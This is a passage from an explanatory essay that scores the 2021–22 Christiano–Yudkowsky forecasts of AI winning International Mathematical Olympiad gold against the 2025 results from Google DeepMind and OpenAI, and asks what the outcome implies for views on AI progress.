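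Public forecasts moved less than one might expect from the benchmark scores. After o3's announcement, the forecast date for strong artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved about a year earlier, to mid-2031. A similar forecast on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, moved from 2030 to 2029. Forecasters may already have expected something like reasoning training, as the January 2025 essay suggests.

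### The Olympiad forecast and its terms

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. Reasoning models later did so. Contestants get three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, and each problem is worth up to 7 points.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky that February. To succeed, an AI had to exist before the International Mathematical Olympiad and earn a gold medal under the contest's time limits in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Christiano first gave less than a 4 per cent chance of success by the end of 2025, then raised this to 8 per cent within a week, after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which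 Christiano later treated as exactly 16 per cent.

Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. This usually meant problem 6, but could mean problem 3, depending on their subjects. Yudkowsky gave no number for this, so we can't use the outcome to compare their forecasts.

One ambiguity remained. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which might have allowed a system built after the July contest. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market on the forecast, includes the detailed conditions that Christiano posted before the 2025 contest:

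- The AI could write ordinary proofs or formal ones that a computer can check. It could generate many candidates but had to choose a single proof for grading.
- Only complete solutions counted, with no partial credit.
- The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.
- Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best.
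- A company could grade its own answers if its conclusion was defensible.

### The result in July 2025

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) noted just before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score. Google's specialised system had come close in 2024 with 28 points out of 42, but had taken longer than the contest allows. At the 2025 contest, experimental reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold.

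The Olympiad certified Google's result. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not entered the competition. OpenAI tested its model separately, under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says that three former medallists graded each of the model's proofs and had to agree on the score.

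OpenAI said it had gone beyond rewards that can be checked automatically, because an Olympiad proof can run to several pages and take experts hours to grade. Google trained a version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning methods, gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints, and had it explore several solutions in parallel. Both models were more general than Google's 2024 system, and OpenAI said it had done very little work specific to the Olympiad.

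The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI and human contestants, because a student's result could change greatly with more time, rewritten questions or a team leader who selected the best of several answers. Christiano's terms already covered most of these points by fixing the time and allowing the AI to choose among its own candidates, so Tao's warning matters more for comparing AI with students than for deciding who made the better forecast.

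Christiano accepted that the condition for gold had been met, and *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved to "yes" that December, so his 8 per cent forecast for gold did badly. His 4 per cent forecast for the hardest problem did well, because under his terms that was problem 6 in 2025, and no AI had solved it.

The gold medal was easier to win in 2025 than in most years. Evan Chen, the coach of the American team, rates Olympiad problems on a difficulty scale called MOHS. The models solved five problems, rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, but not the sixth, rated 50. Epoch AI found only one other contest since 2000 with at least five problems rated 25 or lower. Google's Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from that year's American olympiad, and Google's specialised system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the gold medals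 mainly showed greater reliability and gave little evidence of new abilities.

That makes the result less surprising to someone forecasting in June 2025, but not to someone forecasting in 2021. Before the contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been close to the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had thought a gold medal would most likely come from a specialised theorem prover in a year with a low threshold. Instead, general language models reached a threshold of 35 points. However, he had also thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, and problem 6 was one.

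### How much credit the outcome earns

The table uses the logarithm from the scoring rule to measure how surprising the gold medal was for each forecaster. A lower number means a better forecast.

| Forecast in early 2022 | Chance of gold | Surprise when it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| A trader on the Manifold market | At most 40% | At least 1.3 bits |

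Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because 92 per cent is not much higher than 84. Both thought gold unlikely. The trader in the last row had bet the market down from 58 to 40 per cent and thought even 40 was too high. Other traders evidently thought gold was more likely than Yudkowsky did. The market used play money and behaved oddly at first, so its prices are only rough evidence of what informed people believed.

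One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so someone who considered the two men's general views equally likely beforehand, and thought the forecasts followed directly from them, would now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of 67 per cent. But Christiano called the bet mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had received little investment, so he did not think the bet tested whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. He also thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods.

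Suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that the two numbers reflect their general views, and otherwise both views gave gold the same 12 per cent chance. Then the probability of gold is

Yudkowsky's view: 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 12% = 13%

Christiano's view: 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 12% = 11%

The odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view rise by a factor of only 1.18, from even to about 54 to 46. The one-in-four figure is invented, but the calculation shows how quickly a forecast's support for a theory shrinks when the two are only loosely connected.

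Christiano had also written down in advance how he would update. If AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because a win would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the steady scaling of machine learning. That would multiply the odds by 2.3, a change of 1.2 bits. He said he would update somewhat less if AI won in only some of the years and failed the hardest problems, which is what happened. His planned update is larger than the one from the 54 to 46 calculation because he treated the result as evidence about how AI works as well as about who forecast better.

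The gold medal should count as only a partial surprise after o1, because both came from reasoning models and the training behind them. At one point in 2025 before the contest, when traders already knew about o1 and o3, the Manifold market price implied a 45 per cent chance of gold. Measured against that probability, the medal was a surprise of only 1.2 bits, about a third of the surprise measured against Christiano's 8 per cent. David White, a mathematician quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, thought that models able to solve problems that take about an hour and a half were "right on time" according to METR's trend.
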